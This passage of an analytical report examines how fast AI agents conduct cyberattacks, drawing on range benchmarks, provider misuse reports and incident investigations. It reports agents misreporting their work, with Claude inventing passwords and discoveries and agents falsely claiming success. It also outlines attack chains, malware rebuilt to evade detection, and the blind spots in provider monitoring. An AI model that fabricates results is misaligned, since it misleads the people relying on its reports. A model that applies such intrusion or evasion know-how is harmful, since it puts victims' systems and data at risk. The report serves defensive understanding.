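Extra running time does not help an agent if it only repeats itself. In one of 70 runs in *APT-Agent* (2026), an agent based on GPT-4o broke into a server but failed to get the data out because it kept generating the same command. GPT-4o is an old model, but the problem has not entirely gone away. As a precaution, McFadyen and colleagues still set runs to end if a second model judged three consecutive answers equivalent.

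More often, an agent keeps trying new things that lead nowhere. On AgentCyberRange's networks, 113 of the 156 machines were decoys that were not on any route to the goal, and agents spent many of their steps on them. An experienced tester would rank the machines by how promising they looked. In another failure, agents took over a company's internal wiki but didn't search it properly for the passwords they needed to reach the next machine. PentestGPT-V2, an agent designed for penetration testing, did no better on these cases.

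Researchers can't always tell why an agent stalls. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then got stuck. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the technical skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. More time might help with a planning problem, especially if the agent starts again with a better plan, but it does little to make up for a missing skill.

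Some agents stop too soon, as Codex did after 17 minutes in the Stanford-led test. With a newer model, Codex averaged 85 minutes on AgentCyberRange's networks. The tasks were different, but Codex evidently doesn't always stop early.

Other agents wrongly conclude that they have succeeded. Ranges hide part of this problem. AgentCyberRange checks for proof on each machine and ignores what the agent reports, so a false success adds nothing to the score, though it still wastes time. In AISI's cyber tests, the agents received confirmation when they had completed the task. A real attacker can see whether a password works, but gets no confirmation that a stolen file is the valuable one. McFadyen and colleagues also ran agents on other benchmarks without confirmation, and the agents sometimes replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, especially on medical questions.

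Models lose track partly because they can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and a day-long attack produces far more than that. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) notes that the models behind the original PentestGPT had trouble keeping track of a whole test. The usual remedy is to have the model summarise its earlier work and continue from the summary. In McFadyen and colleagues' main experiments, the model did this whenever the running history passed 130,000 tokens.

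An agent can also carry its progress from one session to the next by keeping notes in a file. It records which machines it has reached, which passwords work and what it plans to do next, and it begins each new session by reading the file. This lets an attack resume after a crash, a spending limit or an overnight break by the operator. But the agent has only the notes to work from. If they omit a failed attempt, it may well repeat it, and if they record a false success, it will base its later steps on that error.

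### The price of another hour

Both models' median runs on Zero Energy cost between $10 and $11 per hour. At that rate, running an agent through an eight-hour night costs about $85. A penetration tester costs several times as much, based on the $60 an hour in the Stanford-led comparison, though the agent's figure again covers only usage fees.

Prices vary far more by model than by hour. AISI estimated that a run of 100 million tokens on The Last Ones costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another downloadable model. But DeepSeek V4-Pro made less progress than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older.

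Irregular proposes a better measure, the cost per success, which divides the cost of all attempts by the number that succeed. If a run costs $85 and 3 in 10 succeed, each success costs about $283. The cost per success is high when the budget for each run is very small, because almost every run ends before the agent can finish. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when most of the extra money is spent on runs that have already made a fatal mistake. For an attacker with many possible victims, the cheapest policy is therefore to give up at some point and try another network, even if the agent could keep going for ten more hours.

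### What a practice network leaves out

The fastest complete attack in this kind of evidence is a staged demonstration. In 2025, Unit 42 used AI to simulate a ransomware attack from beginning to end in about 25 minutes. That is about 115 times faster than the two-day median in Palo Alto Networks' real cases, but the real cases include nights, wrong turns and deliberate waiting, and in a demonstration the same people set up both the attacker and the target. The demonstration shows that the steps can run in 25 minutes if nothing gets in the way, but not how often that happens.

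Practice networks are more demanding, but they also leave out things that would affect how long an attack takes. Most of these omissions make agents look faster than they would be in a real company.

| What the range leaves out | Effect on the measured attack | Measured speed |
|---|---|---|
| The break-in (The Last Ones) | The clock starts once the attacker is inside | Too high |
| People who respond to alerts | Nobody removes the agent or closes the accounts it uses | Too high |
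| A penalty for noise | The agent can scan and guess as fast as it likes | Too high |
| Networks with no planted route | The agent never searches for a way through that isn't there | Too high |
| Successes after the time limit | Slow successes count as failures, so only quick ones have a time | Too high |
| Real users | The agent never waits for someone to log in, but has no careless people to exploit | Either way |
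| Old and neglected systems | The network has fewer easy openings | Too low |
| A human operator's help | Nobody steers the agent away from dead ends | Probably too low |

The effect of each omission is mostly unknown, but AgentCyberRange measures how much knowing the network's layout helps. In some runs, Liu and colleagues gave the agents a map of the network, which helped several of them only a little. When the agents also received details of the weaknesses, GPT-5.5's success rate rose from 31.7% to 46.3%. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in finding the weaknesses, and an attacker who has bought inside information would save that time.

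Some of these objections don't apply to Zero Energy, but it raises new ones. It had no planted route, and software on its machines blocked suspicious activity automatically. But an error in the network's set-up let the agents reach protected systems without first taking over the outer machines. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards against misuse and one of Windows' own protections. All of this made the attack easier and probably faster. But AISI notes that larger budgets, better agent software or a person steering the agent could improve the results. The network was also small and ran entirely on the company's own machines, whereas most organisations now rely on cloud services. It is hard to say whether that made the agents faster or slower.

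No person or AI system responded to the agents on Zero Energy. In AgentCyberRange, another AI agent defended some of the networks, watching for signs such as repeated failed log-ins and noisy scans. Some networks also had antivirus software and honeypots, which are decoy systems meant to attract intruders. The attacking agents often recovered quickly when the antivirus removed a file they had planted, but they were poor at staying hidden. They repeatedly set off the honeypots and left warnings in the logs.

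Newer models have not obviously fixed this. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52% on evading detection, compared with 51% for the older model. It had no success against fully hardened targets. If an attacker has to slow such an agent down to keep it hidden, an attack would take longer than the times measured on practice ranges, and none of these tests measured how much longer.

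However, an agent's noise matters only if defenders detect it. AISI has also run agents against a copy of its own systems, with the same defences, and one basic commercial alerting product flagged none of their activity. At a company that relies on a product like that, an agent could work at full speed, and the times measured on an undefended range may be roughly accurate.

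## What AI companies see when their models are misused

Practice networks show what agents can do when researchers choose the target and set the rules. Several providers, the companies that run the models, publish accounts of misuse that show how attackers use agents against real organisations. The best-known case is the Chinese espionage campaign of September 2025, which also appears in MITRE's catalogue. Anthropic calls the group behind it GTG-1002.

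### What reaches the provider

When an attacker uses a commercial model, the model runs on computers the provider controls, while the hacking tools usually run on the attacker's own. The attacker's software sends the model a request containing the attacker's instructions and the history of the session. The model replies with a tool call, such as an instruction to scan a machine. The attacker's software runs the scan and sends the output back in its next request. The provider can therefore read the prompts, the tool calls and any output that comes back, and it knows which account sent each request and when.

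An AI provider may have evidence that victims rarely do, such as the operator's stated goal and plans the agent never carried out. But the provider sees the victim's network only through the output the model receives. If a tool copies a database straight to the attacker's server and returns only a line saying it has finished, the provider doesn't see the data or learn what the attacker did with it.

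Request times also don't show what happened between requests. If a request arrives 40 seconds after the model issues a tool call, the tool may have run for all 40 seconds, or the operator may have taken 35 seconds to approve the call and the tool five to run. A gap of several hours may mean the attacker was asleep or working with another company's model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different points in an operation. A provider also identifies the account rather than the person using it, so an attacker with a stolen access key looks like the customer who owns it.

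In *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, Schneier (2025) predicted that within a year attackers would be running models on their own machines, where providers could not monitor their use. Many attackers were still using commercial models in the summer of 2026, but those who had switched would not appear in providers' records.

Published cases also leave out attackers whom the provider failed to notice. Anthropic based one study on 832 accounts that it had found through automated safeguards and its own investigations, then banned for cyber misuse. GTG-1002's attack was eventually detected because it was sustained. Someone who used a model for an hour a week would be harder to spot, so the published cases probably over-represent busy, fast operations.

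### Thirty targets and a few break-ins

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) lists technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies among the roughly 30 targets. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September and spent ten days mapping it and banning accounts. It confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions; VentureBeat reported four.

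The operators had built software that ran many copies of Anthropic's model Claude through Claude Code. An operator entered a target, and Claude scanned it and looked for weaknesses, often while other copies worked on other targets. A person then decided whether to break in. People also approved the use of stolen passwords and chose which data to take. Anthropic's shorter web page of the same title gives the number of important human decisions as "perhaps 4-6" per campaign, which seems to mean per target.

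The full report gives durations for two parts of an attack:

| Example | Claude's work | Operator's work |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a flaw | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes |
| Extracting a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes |

The last column is the time a person spent supervising Claude. Neither row gives the time a person would need to do the same work. Anthropic presents both rows as examples and does not say how many attacks the ranges are based on.

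Claude also invented some of its results. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret discoveries, so the operators had to check its findings. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous capabilities, told Congress in December 2025 that this checking took extra time and made the operation less effective (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). Anthropic has not published how much time the checking took, or whether the minutes in the table include it.

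### How Anthropic counted "80 to 90 percent"

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the work, but defines the work differently in different places. The figure is a share of "tactical" work in the full report, of the whole campaign on the web page, and of campaign tasks in Graham's written testimony. A share of tasks can differ from a share of time. For example, if Claude ran 90 scans and humans made ten decisions, Claude would have done 90% of the tasks, even if the decisions took longer than the scans.

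The 10–20% figure also does not fit the two timed examples very well. In those, the operator's share of the time was between about 1% and 14%, depending on which ends of the ranges one combines. The operators may have done more in other parts of the campaign, or Anthropic may have been counting something other than time.

Anthropic inferred Claude's share of the tactical work from "operational tempo, request volumes, and activity patterns". These are good evidence of how much Claude did, but not of how much people did, because a provider cannot see operators working away from its model. The share also seems to exclude the work of building the software that ran Claude. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called this the hardest part of the system and "human intensive".

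Even an exact figure for the share of work Claude did would not show how fast the attack was. If Claude did 90% of the work at a human pace, the operator would get more done, but the attack would take just as long. If the percentage refers to the hours people would have needed, and Claude's part took no time, the hands-on work would be at most five to ten times faster, because people would still have to do the remaining 10–20%.

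Graham's "preliminary estimate" was that Claude did the work of a ten-person team managed by one operator. This is a claim about labour rather than speed, since ten people could take the same time as one operator using Claude. It is also not independent of the 80–90% figure, which Graham offered in support of it.

### Agents that kept office hours

The campaign did not run round the clock. Klein told CyberScoop that the group mostly worked from 9am to 6pm, took weekends off and appeared not to work on a Chinese holiday. Graham said the operators also took lunch breaks. Anthropic used this timetable as part of its evidence that the group was Chinese. These working hours cover 45 of the 168 hours in a week, so the agents were mostly idle for almost three-quarters of the week.

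Anthropic has not explained why the operators left the agents idle at night, but the need for human approval would have made night work less useful. In a hypothetical attack, agents work in six three-hour stretches, and an operator must approve each stretch after the first. If the attack starts at 9:00 and someone is always available to approve, it takes 18 hours. If the operator works from 9:00 to 18:00 and the agents stop at night, it takes 33 hours. If the operator instead approves the fourth stretch just before leaving, the agents finish it at 21:00 and wait until morning for the next approval. The attack then takes 30 hours, so night work saves only three hours unless the operator lets the agents make some of the decisions.

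Claude's notes probably also saved the operators time. Sessions spanned several days, and the agents recorded the machines, passwords and data they had found, so a campaign could resume after a break without anyone having to reconstruct its progress.

### Several requests per second

The most striking speed figure from the case was a mistake. Anthropic's web page of 13 November 2025 originally stated that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. The next day Anthropic corrected this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second" and added a note acknowledging the error. The full report also gives "multiple operations per second". *Anthropic says it 'disrupted' what it calls 'the first documented case'* (Smith, 2025), published in Fortune that same morning, quoted the corrected wording. Coverage that still gives thousands per second repeats the withdrawn figure, which was about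 a thousand times too high.

The corrected figure is still easy to overinterpret. At three requests a second, 3,000 requests take about 17 minutes, so the peak may have been short. The rate also seems to cover the whole operation. If thirty agents each send a request every ten seconds, together they send three a second, but an experienced person can sometimes match the pace of a single agent.

Anthropic argues that the request rate proves Claude was working autonomously and not answering an operator's questions one by one. This is a reasonable inference, because nobody can read and approve several requests a second. The rate is much weaker evidence of how long an attack took.

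### Months into 48 hours

According to VentureBeat, GTG-1002 compressed "three- to six-month campaigns" into 24 to 48 hours, which would make the attacks roughly 45 to 180 times faster. This claim is not in Anthropic's full report or on its web page. VentureBeat also attributes the phrases "10-15 skilled operators" and "months of preparation" to the report, but neither is in it.

The claim may have come from VentureBeat's interview with Klein, who said that "what took months now takes days". He did not name the human campaigns he had in mind or say what start and end points he used. An intrusion of one or two days is plausible, since the two timed examples add up to between 3 and 10 hours of Claude's work. But spies often choose to stay in a network for months, and GTG-1002 seems to have wanted to do the same, since Anthropic found evidence that the group handed its access to other teams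 for longer operations. Comparing a whole human campaign with only the AI-run opening of another would greatly exaggerate the speed-up.

### The missing indicators

Many security researchers disliked the report, and some told BleepingComputer that it was "made up" (*Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt*, 2025). They complained mainly that it contained no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as network addresses and file fingerprints, that let others check for the same attack. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, an article from the University of Melbourne, notes that investigators usually publish such evidence. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote on LinkedIn that defenders could do nothing with the report and that existing products already detected the tools it described.

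The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* contrasts Anthropic's paper with a report from the security firm Volexity a month earlier. Volexity also concluded that a group with suspected links to China was using language models, but it published indicators and explained that it based this conclusion on several clues, including the group's tempo and some nonsensical decisions.

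Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. Graham later told Congress that the recipients included other leading AI companies. This sharing answers the complaint that Anthropic left defenders with nothing, but only for those who received the indicators, and it does not help anyone else verify the report.

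Publishing the indicators would have let victims find the attack in their own logs and time it themselves. But indicators such as network addresses cannot show whether a person or a model chose a command. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, asked for details more relevant to speed: how often people had intervened, where the model had failed, and which tasks AI had accelerated beyond what standard tools could do. A scanner can test thousands of addresses quickly without AI, so Anthropic's account of fast scanning does not show how much Claude added.

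Most of the attacks failed, and Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) raises the possibility that the group would have broken into more organisations if people had done more of the work. Nobody can tell without a similar campaign run by people for comparison. Dan Tentler, a security specialist quoted in the article, did not believe that attackers could get so much out of models that frustrated everyone else. Results on practice networks have since resolved much of the general doubt about what agents can do, but they came from later models, so they don't confirm what Claude did in September 2025.

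### Faster cases in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers attacks from December 2025 to August 2026 and includes more timings. It also has sections for indicators of compromise, which other organisations can use to look for some of these attackers in their own records.

| Case | What the clock covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise software company | First access to bulk data theft | "only hours" |
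| One victim's cloud systems | One stolen developer token to full control | about 3 hours |
| Log-in tokens for over 40 companies | Copying them from stored session data | about 34 hours |
| About 30 AI companies | One group's attacks on all of them | about 4 days |

The first three cases involve suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment not to publish it. Taking full control of a company's cloud systems in three hours is fast, but Anthropic doesn't say how long the same work takes people. Going from access to theft in "only hours" is not exceptional, since the fastest quarter of Palo Alto Networks' cases took 72 minutes or less.

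Anthropic describes these attacks as "breaches completed in two to three hours". But in the three-hour case, it took three hours to get from a stolen token to control of the cloud systems, and the data was stolen afterwards.

The other two cases are mostly about throughput. In the 34-hour case, the attackers breached a software provider that served many customers and copied out log-in tokens for more than 40 corporate networks. AI agents did nearly all of this work. The average is about 51 minutes per company, but this does not measure how long each break-in took, because the attackers did not break into the companies one after another. The group that attacked 30 AI companies found one method that worked and repeated it with small changes. It averaged seven or eight targets a day but never reached its stated goal, access to an unreleased Claude model.

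One French-speaking hacktivist targeted 42 organisations and got into the internal systems of at least 14, or one in three. GTG-1002 got into about one in eight of its targets, if VentureBeat's count of four is right. The targets differed, so the comparison is weak evidence about skill, but the hacktivist's campaign shows that one person with agents could sustain an operation on a scale that would once have suggested a team.

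The 2026 cases also contain better evidence of agents working continuously. A Chinese-speaking group that Anthropic calls GTG-10007 had agents search for software flaws around the clock, including while its operators were away. The group also ran 13 agents on a schedule to collect publicly available material. But its operators took a direct part in the intrusions, so the continuous work was mainly preparation and intelligence-gathering.

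A Russian espionage group came closer to unattended activity inside victims' systems. Scheduled jobs renewed its stolen log-in tokens and copied files from victims' cloud storage without human involvement, though an ordinary script can do that too. AI probably made more difference when security products detected the group's malware, because its AI agents rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. This shortens the delay that a new detection causes an attacker, but Anthropic does not say by how much.

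Across the cases, people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. Anthropic notes that a person directed every step of several of the most serious compromises. It selected the cases because they were notable or novel, so their speeds are not typical of misuse in general.

OpenAI and Google have described similar trends but given less detail on timing. Shortly before the GTG-1002 report, OpenAI concluded in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" without gaining new offensive abilities. The case studies in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) cover scams, the targeting of individuals and covert influence campaigns, and include no intrusions whose speed could be measured.

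In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that attackers used AI for "productivity gains" in reconnaissance, deceptive messages and malware development. This describes faster preparation more than faster movement through a network. By May, the group was describing AI use on an "industrial" scale. The group's evidence is broader than a model provider's usage records because it combines information from Gemini, Google's own model, with Mandiant's investigations of break-ins. Mandiant's investigators can examine the victim's machines and see what the attacker took, whichever company's model the attacker used.

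## Single intrusions timed by incident responders

Incident responders investigate break-ins from the victim's side. In 2026, responders at four companies each published the total time taken by one intrusion that they concluded AI had largely carried out. The times range from about an hour to three days.

### An hour with a long gap in it

The shortest of the four intrusions took place on 10 May 2026. The attacker got in through a known flaw in marimo, a data-analysis program that the victim had left open to the internet, and finished by copying an internal database. Sysdig, a cloud-security company, recorded the attacker's commands. Clark (2026) writes in *AI agent at the wheel* that the attack took under an hour, but his timestamps add up to 69 minutes.

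| Phase | Time (UTC) | Length |
|---|---|---|
| First server: search for passwords and keys | 18:23:44 to about 18:38 | about 15 minutes |
| Pause | about 18:38 to 19:26:31 | 48 minutes |
| Victim's cloud account: search for a key to a second server | 19:26:31 to 19:30:30 | 4 minutes |
| Second server: theft of the database | 19:30:30 to 19:32:23 | 113 seconds |

Clark does not say when the first session ended, but he writes that the cloud phase began 48 minutes later. Elsewhere he puts that gap at four minutes. The cloud phase itself lasted four minutes, so he may have confused the two intervals.

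The 48-minute pause makes up 70% of the elapsed time, leaving at most 21 minutes of active time. Clark suggests that the attacker was moving the stolen keys from one set of tools to another. If a person had to do this by hand, the pause may be the time that passed before someone did it. An agent that continued without pausing would have finished in about 21 minutes without doing any step faster.

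Clark attributes only the work after the break-in to the agent, and most of his evidence comes from the last 113 seconds. Alger (2026), in *AI Agent Conducted a Cyberattack on Its Own*, mentions this limit but then writes that AI drove the attack entirely.

Sysdig has not estimated how long a person would have needed. Clark told Alger that AI helps attackers "compress hours of manual analysis and decision-making into minutes", but he was talking about attackers in general. His own report suggests comparing agents with scripts instead: "We are watching attackers replace their scripts with AI." A script written for this victim would probably have copied the database at least as fast as the agent did, but someone would have had to write it first. Clark argues that agents mainly save attackers this preparation, because they can work out an attack as they go. The 69 minutes are counted from the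 break-in, so they don't reflect that saving.

Clark also does not identify the victim or say whether the network was a decoy. If it was, the database may have been easier to reach than it would be in a real company.

### Six hours that start after the break-in

Google's time includes some of the preparation but seems to leave out the break-in. In the second quarter of 2026, an attacker who was probably after money broke into an organisation's cloud systems. According to SecurityBrief Asia, the attacker then planned, built and ran a campaign to collect log-in details in less than six hours.

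SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* attributes the investigation to Mandiant and reports that the attacker built the system from a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of instructions for agents. The instruction files served as playbooks for scanning and collecting log-in details. The agents managed the scans and, according to CyberInsider, fixed errors as they came up. They compromised thousands of credentials. SiliconANGLE calls the playbooks "preconfigured", so the attacker may have written them before the timed period began.

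The agents' traffic came from the victim's own network addresses, which suggests that the attacker used the victim's cloud as a base to attack other systems. In ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, Google describes the case as a "mass exploitation campaign". The six hours therefore better reflect how quickly an attacker with a foothold could set up and run an operation against many systems than how quickly the agents could have moved through any one of them.

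ITPro compares the attacker's speed and scale with those of larger, better-resourced groups. This is a comparison of labour, and it doesn't include how long human attackers would take, so there is no human figure to compare with the six hours.

### Two estimates in weeks

The other two cases include human times for comparison. *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* (Cruz, Bareil and colleagues, 2026) describes the intrusion that Unit 42 estimated at about two weeks of human work. The attacker finished in under ten hours. The investigators list five phases but do not say how long each one took.

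The attacker entered through a public interface to the company's software, and an agent mapped the services inside. Other agents searched the company's source code for passwords. The attacker used what they found to take over the system that stored the administrators' credentials. The attacker then misused the company's automated system for building software to get the keys to its cloud accounts. Finally, the attacker used those keys to run the company's own AI services for further work, at the company's expense.

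A person set the goals and made the important decisions. The agents carried out the steps, shared their results and changed the plan as they went. They set up several separate ways back into the network. The attacker also had them leave an 80-page report on the company's security weaknesses. Unit 42 does not say whether the ten hours include writing the report.

It is also unclear what the attacker was holding to ransom. Cruz and colleagues list stolen passwords, administrator credentials and cloud keys, but no customer records. They call the case a "ransom attack" on the report's main page and a "ransomware attack" in another copy, but they don't describe the attacker encrypting anything in either version.

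The two-week estimate is for a coordinated effort by "multiple red teams", groups of professionals who attack a company with its permission. Unit 42 does not give the number of teams or people. Penetration tests often last about two weeks, so the estimate may partly reflect how long clients usually hire such teams. Red teams also take care not to damage the client's systems, a precaution criminals can skip.

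The assumed team size hardly affects the estimate of speed, but it greatly affects the estimate of labour saved. If Unit 42 meant three teams of four people, each person working ten eight-hour days, the work would take 960 person-hours, or 96 for every hour the attack took. In calendar time, the attack would be only about 34 times as fast. If Unit 42 meant just a handful of people, the labour saving would be far smaller, but the speedup would be the same.

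Sygnia, an Israeli security company, investigated a longer attack by a lone extortionist on a large organisation's Amazon cloud systems. The attacker went from first access to broad control of the cloud in about 72 hours, according to Elektrine's *Sygnia*, a summary of the findings. One person would normally need several weeks for an operation of this size, according to *Lone Hacker Uses AI to Successfully Breach AWS Cloud Environment* (2026), a notice from ThaiCERT, Thailand's national computer-emergency team. This baseline is better defined than Unit 42's because it compares one person with AI to one person without it, but it is still an estimate.

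The attacker started from an internet-facing application and spread to cloud infrastructure, source code, software build systems and data stores. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm involving AI, records that the attacker reportedly stole credentials and sensitive information, then pressured the victim by showing that they could disrupt its services. ThaiCERT describes an extortion attempt, while OODA Loop's *Lone Attacker Uses AI to Breach AWS Cloud Environment in 72 Hours* reports that the attacker succeeded.

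OODA Loop also quotes Sygnia as saying that the AI sped up reconnaissance, writing attack tools, structuring commands and adapting the attack to the victim's systems. These tasks cover most of the technical work, but the quote does not show how much the agents did unsupervised.

A large part of the difference between 72 hours and several weeks could come from persistence. If "several weeks" means three and the person works 40 hours a week, the attack takes the person 120 hours of work spread over 504 calendar hours. If the agents ran for all 72 hours, they finished in one-seventh of the time but worked only 1.7 times as fast. The rest of the gain came from working through nights and weekends. If the agents were active for only 24 of the 72 hours, they worked five times as fast as the person. The 72-hour figure does not separate active time from pauses, so it fits either case.

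### How the investigators knew that AI was involved

The most direct evidence comes from Unit 42, which observed parallel calls to several leading AI models. The attacker had taken over the victim's own AI services, which may be how the investigators saw some of these calls. They also found the agents' shared notes, and scripts that they judged with high confidence to be AI-generated, based on elements of the scripts' user interfaces. During the ransom negotiations, the attacker also told them about the agents. An attacker demanding a ransom has reason to exaggerate, so this would be weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with what the investigators found.

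The evidence in Google's case is also strong, because the investigators could describe the prompt and the agents' instructions. The attacker set up the agents in the victim's cloud, so Mandiant could probably examine them.

Sygnia had less evidence that the attacker used AI. It cited the attacker's scripts, structured reports and highly parallel activity, but did not identify a model. A good programmer can write similar scripts, and ordinary automation can run many tasks at once.

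Clark makes the most detailed argument. He accepts that a sophisticated script can be fast and do many things in parallel, so he asks instead whether someone wrote the commands before the session or something composed them during it. He gives four reasons to think that a model composed them:

- A comment in Chinese, meaning roughly "see what else we can do", appeared in the middle of the commands.
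- The commands produced output in a form that suits a program better than a human reader.
- The attacker found a password in a file and used it in the commands that followed.
- The attacker copied particular tables from a database that nothing on the server had identified.

The last reason is weaker than Clark suggests. Eight seconds before copying the first table, the attacker had asked the database for a list of its tables. The attacker could have chosen from that list, rather than guessing the names from a general idea of what such databases contain, as Clark argues must have happened. Clark concedes that a script could reuse a password it had found, and that human programmers sometimes format output in the same ways. The planning comment is harder to explain with a script. Together, the four reasons make a model the most likely explanation, though they don't rule out that a person was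 helping it.

The attacker's speed adds little to this argument. Clark describes the pace on the second server as one block of commands every ten seconds in one place and as "sub-second" in another. The attacker ran eight sessions in 113 seconds, so the sessions began about 16 seconds apart on average. That is closer to the 23.9 seconds between inputs that Palo Alto Networks gives for people than to its 1.4 seconds for AI. But each session bundled several commands, so the time between sessions is not quite the same measure as the time between inputs.

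### Why the four times cannot be ranked

| Case | Elapsed time | Start and end point | Human baseline and its source | Evidence of AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sysdig | 69 minutes | First access to theft of one database | None for this case; Clark speaks of "hours" in general | Planning comment, format of commands, reuse of earlier output |
| Google and Mandiant | under 6 hours | Planning, after the break-in, to thousands of compromised credentials | None in hours; ITPro compares the attacker with larger groups | Prompt and agent instructions |
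| Unit 42 | under 10 hours | Breach of a public interface to use of the victim's AI services | About two weeks for several red teams; Unit 42's estimate | Model calls, notes between agents, style of scripts, attacker's statement |
| Sygnia | about 72 hours | First access to broad control of the cloud | Several weeks for one person; reported by ThaiCERT | Scripts, structured reports, parallel activity |

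Sysdig's attacker was not necessarily faster than the other three, because copying one database is a much smaller job than taking over a company's source code, administrator accounts and cloud. Unit 42's attacker had stolen passwords well before the end of the ten hours, and timing the intrusion only up to that theft would have given a shorter time, perhaps a much shorter one.

The starting point matters just as much. Google starts timing when the attacker is already inside. Sysdig's attacker was also already inside by the first use of the stolen cloud keys, and timing the attack from then would have given just under six minutes. Timing it from the log-in to the second server would have given 113 seconds. The longest of these times for the same theft is 36 times the shortest.

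Dividing each human baseline by the agents' time gives a calendar-time speed-up of about 34 times from Unit 42's figures and, if "several weeks" means three, about seven times from Sygnia's. We can't use these ratios to compare the agents' abilities, because Unit 42's baseline is for several teams, Sygnia's is for one person, and the attackers stopped at different points.

### The FBI's three hours

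In December 2026, Jason Bilnoski, the FBI's deputy assistant director of cyber operations, told CNBC that the bureau had seen AI-driven intrusions go from break-in to data theft in under three hours, well below most of these figures. Okeke (2026), in *FBI warns AI can carry out cyberattacks in hours*, reports the interview but does not name any of the cases or say how many there were. The article's headline also compares this speed with weeks of human work, but Okeke gives no source for the comparison.

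The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert dated 13 November, describes an open-source system of AI agents that both criminals and state-backed spies have used. The FBI wrote that in some intrusions the attackers went from "initial targeting" to privileged access in under three hours. After that, an attacker may still have to find the data and copy it out, which could take minutes or days.

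The FBI takes that figure from an outside source, probably Microsoft. *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026) reports that Microsoft found the same interval in multiple attacks by a Chinese state-aligned group, although most of the group's attempts failed. The interval may leave out part of the work. According to *FBI ARTEX Alert* (Todd), the same group made more than 151,000 failed sign-in attempts over five days, then got into other accounts with credentials it had already stolen. If Microsoft starts timing when the group first targets a victim, the interval would exclude any time spent stealing those credentials beforehand.

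A second alert, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), came out three days before the interview. The bureau calls such attacks "significantly faster" than human activity but does not say how much faster.

Bilnoski may have been describing cases from the FBI's own investigations, or he may have attached Microsoft's figure to a later end point. Either way, his claim is almost certainly true of some intrusions. Sysdig's attacker went from break-in to theft in 69 minutes, with an agent doing at least part of the work. But attackers who do not use AI can also steal data within three hours. In the fastest quarter of Palo Alto Networks' cases, with or without AI, attackers reached confirmed data theft within 72 minutes.

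### Were the techniques old and only the pace new?

The attacker in Sygnia's *Inside an AI-Assisted Cloud Attack: Familiar Techniques at Unfamiliar Speed* used established methods and exploited gaps in how the victim managed passwords and accounts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target*. Unit 42 similarly found that the attacker in its case had not needed a previously unknown flaw or elite skills. Clark recognised the route from the first server to the cloud because earlier attacks using the same flaw had followed it.

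Ordinary defences still worked, which supports this finding. The attacker in Unit 42's case tried to plant backdoors by changing the files that configure the company's cloud, but existing rules about who could change those files stopped the attempt.

Matching an attack's techniques to MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue is a common but weaker argument that the attack was familiar, because the catalogue's entries are broad. Breaking in through an internet-facing application is a single technique, whether the flaw is ten years old or newly discovered by an agent. Unit 42 counted more than 50 ATT&CK techniques, and Sygnia matched every technique it saw to an entry, but an attack can fit the catalogue completely and still contain something new.

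Some of the methods in these cases were new, or at least unusual. The attacker in Unit 42's case used the victim's own AI services to carry on the attack. Clark argues that an agent writes new commands for each victim, which makes it harder for defenders to recognise an attacker by a familiar sequence of commands. This change in method would matter even if agents were no faster than people.

A case outside the four shows that agents can also find new flaws during an attack. Okeke describes an attack, investigated by Amazon, in which a suspected Chinese operator used AI agents against East Asian universities. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in a program for handling medical images and eventually gained full control of the server. They placed files on the server about 11 minutes after surveying the software.

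The claim about pace also needs qualifying, because none of these elapsed times would stand out among ordinary intrusions. Sygnia's 72 hours is longer than the two-day median time to data theft in Palo Alto Networks' cases and slightly shorter than the 79 hours in Sophos's. Sysdig's 69 minutes is close to the 72-minute mark for the fastest quarter of Palo Alto Networks' cases. Unit 42's ten hours falls in between.

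The Unit 42 and Sygnia cases do stand out for how much the attackers did in that time. Someone who steals files from the first server they reach may be finished in an hour, but these attackers took over several different kinds of system, and the one in the Sygnia case apparently worked alone. The investigators' claim is therefore about the amount of work done per hour or per person, and it depends heavily on their estimates of how long people would have taken. Unit 42 could check its estimate by asking a red team that has never seen the network to repeat the attack on a copy of it.

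## The time between commands in attack logs

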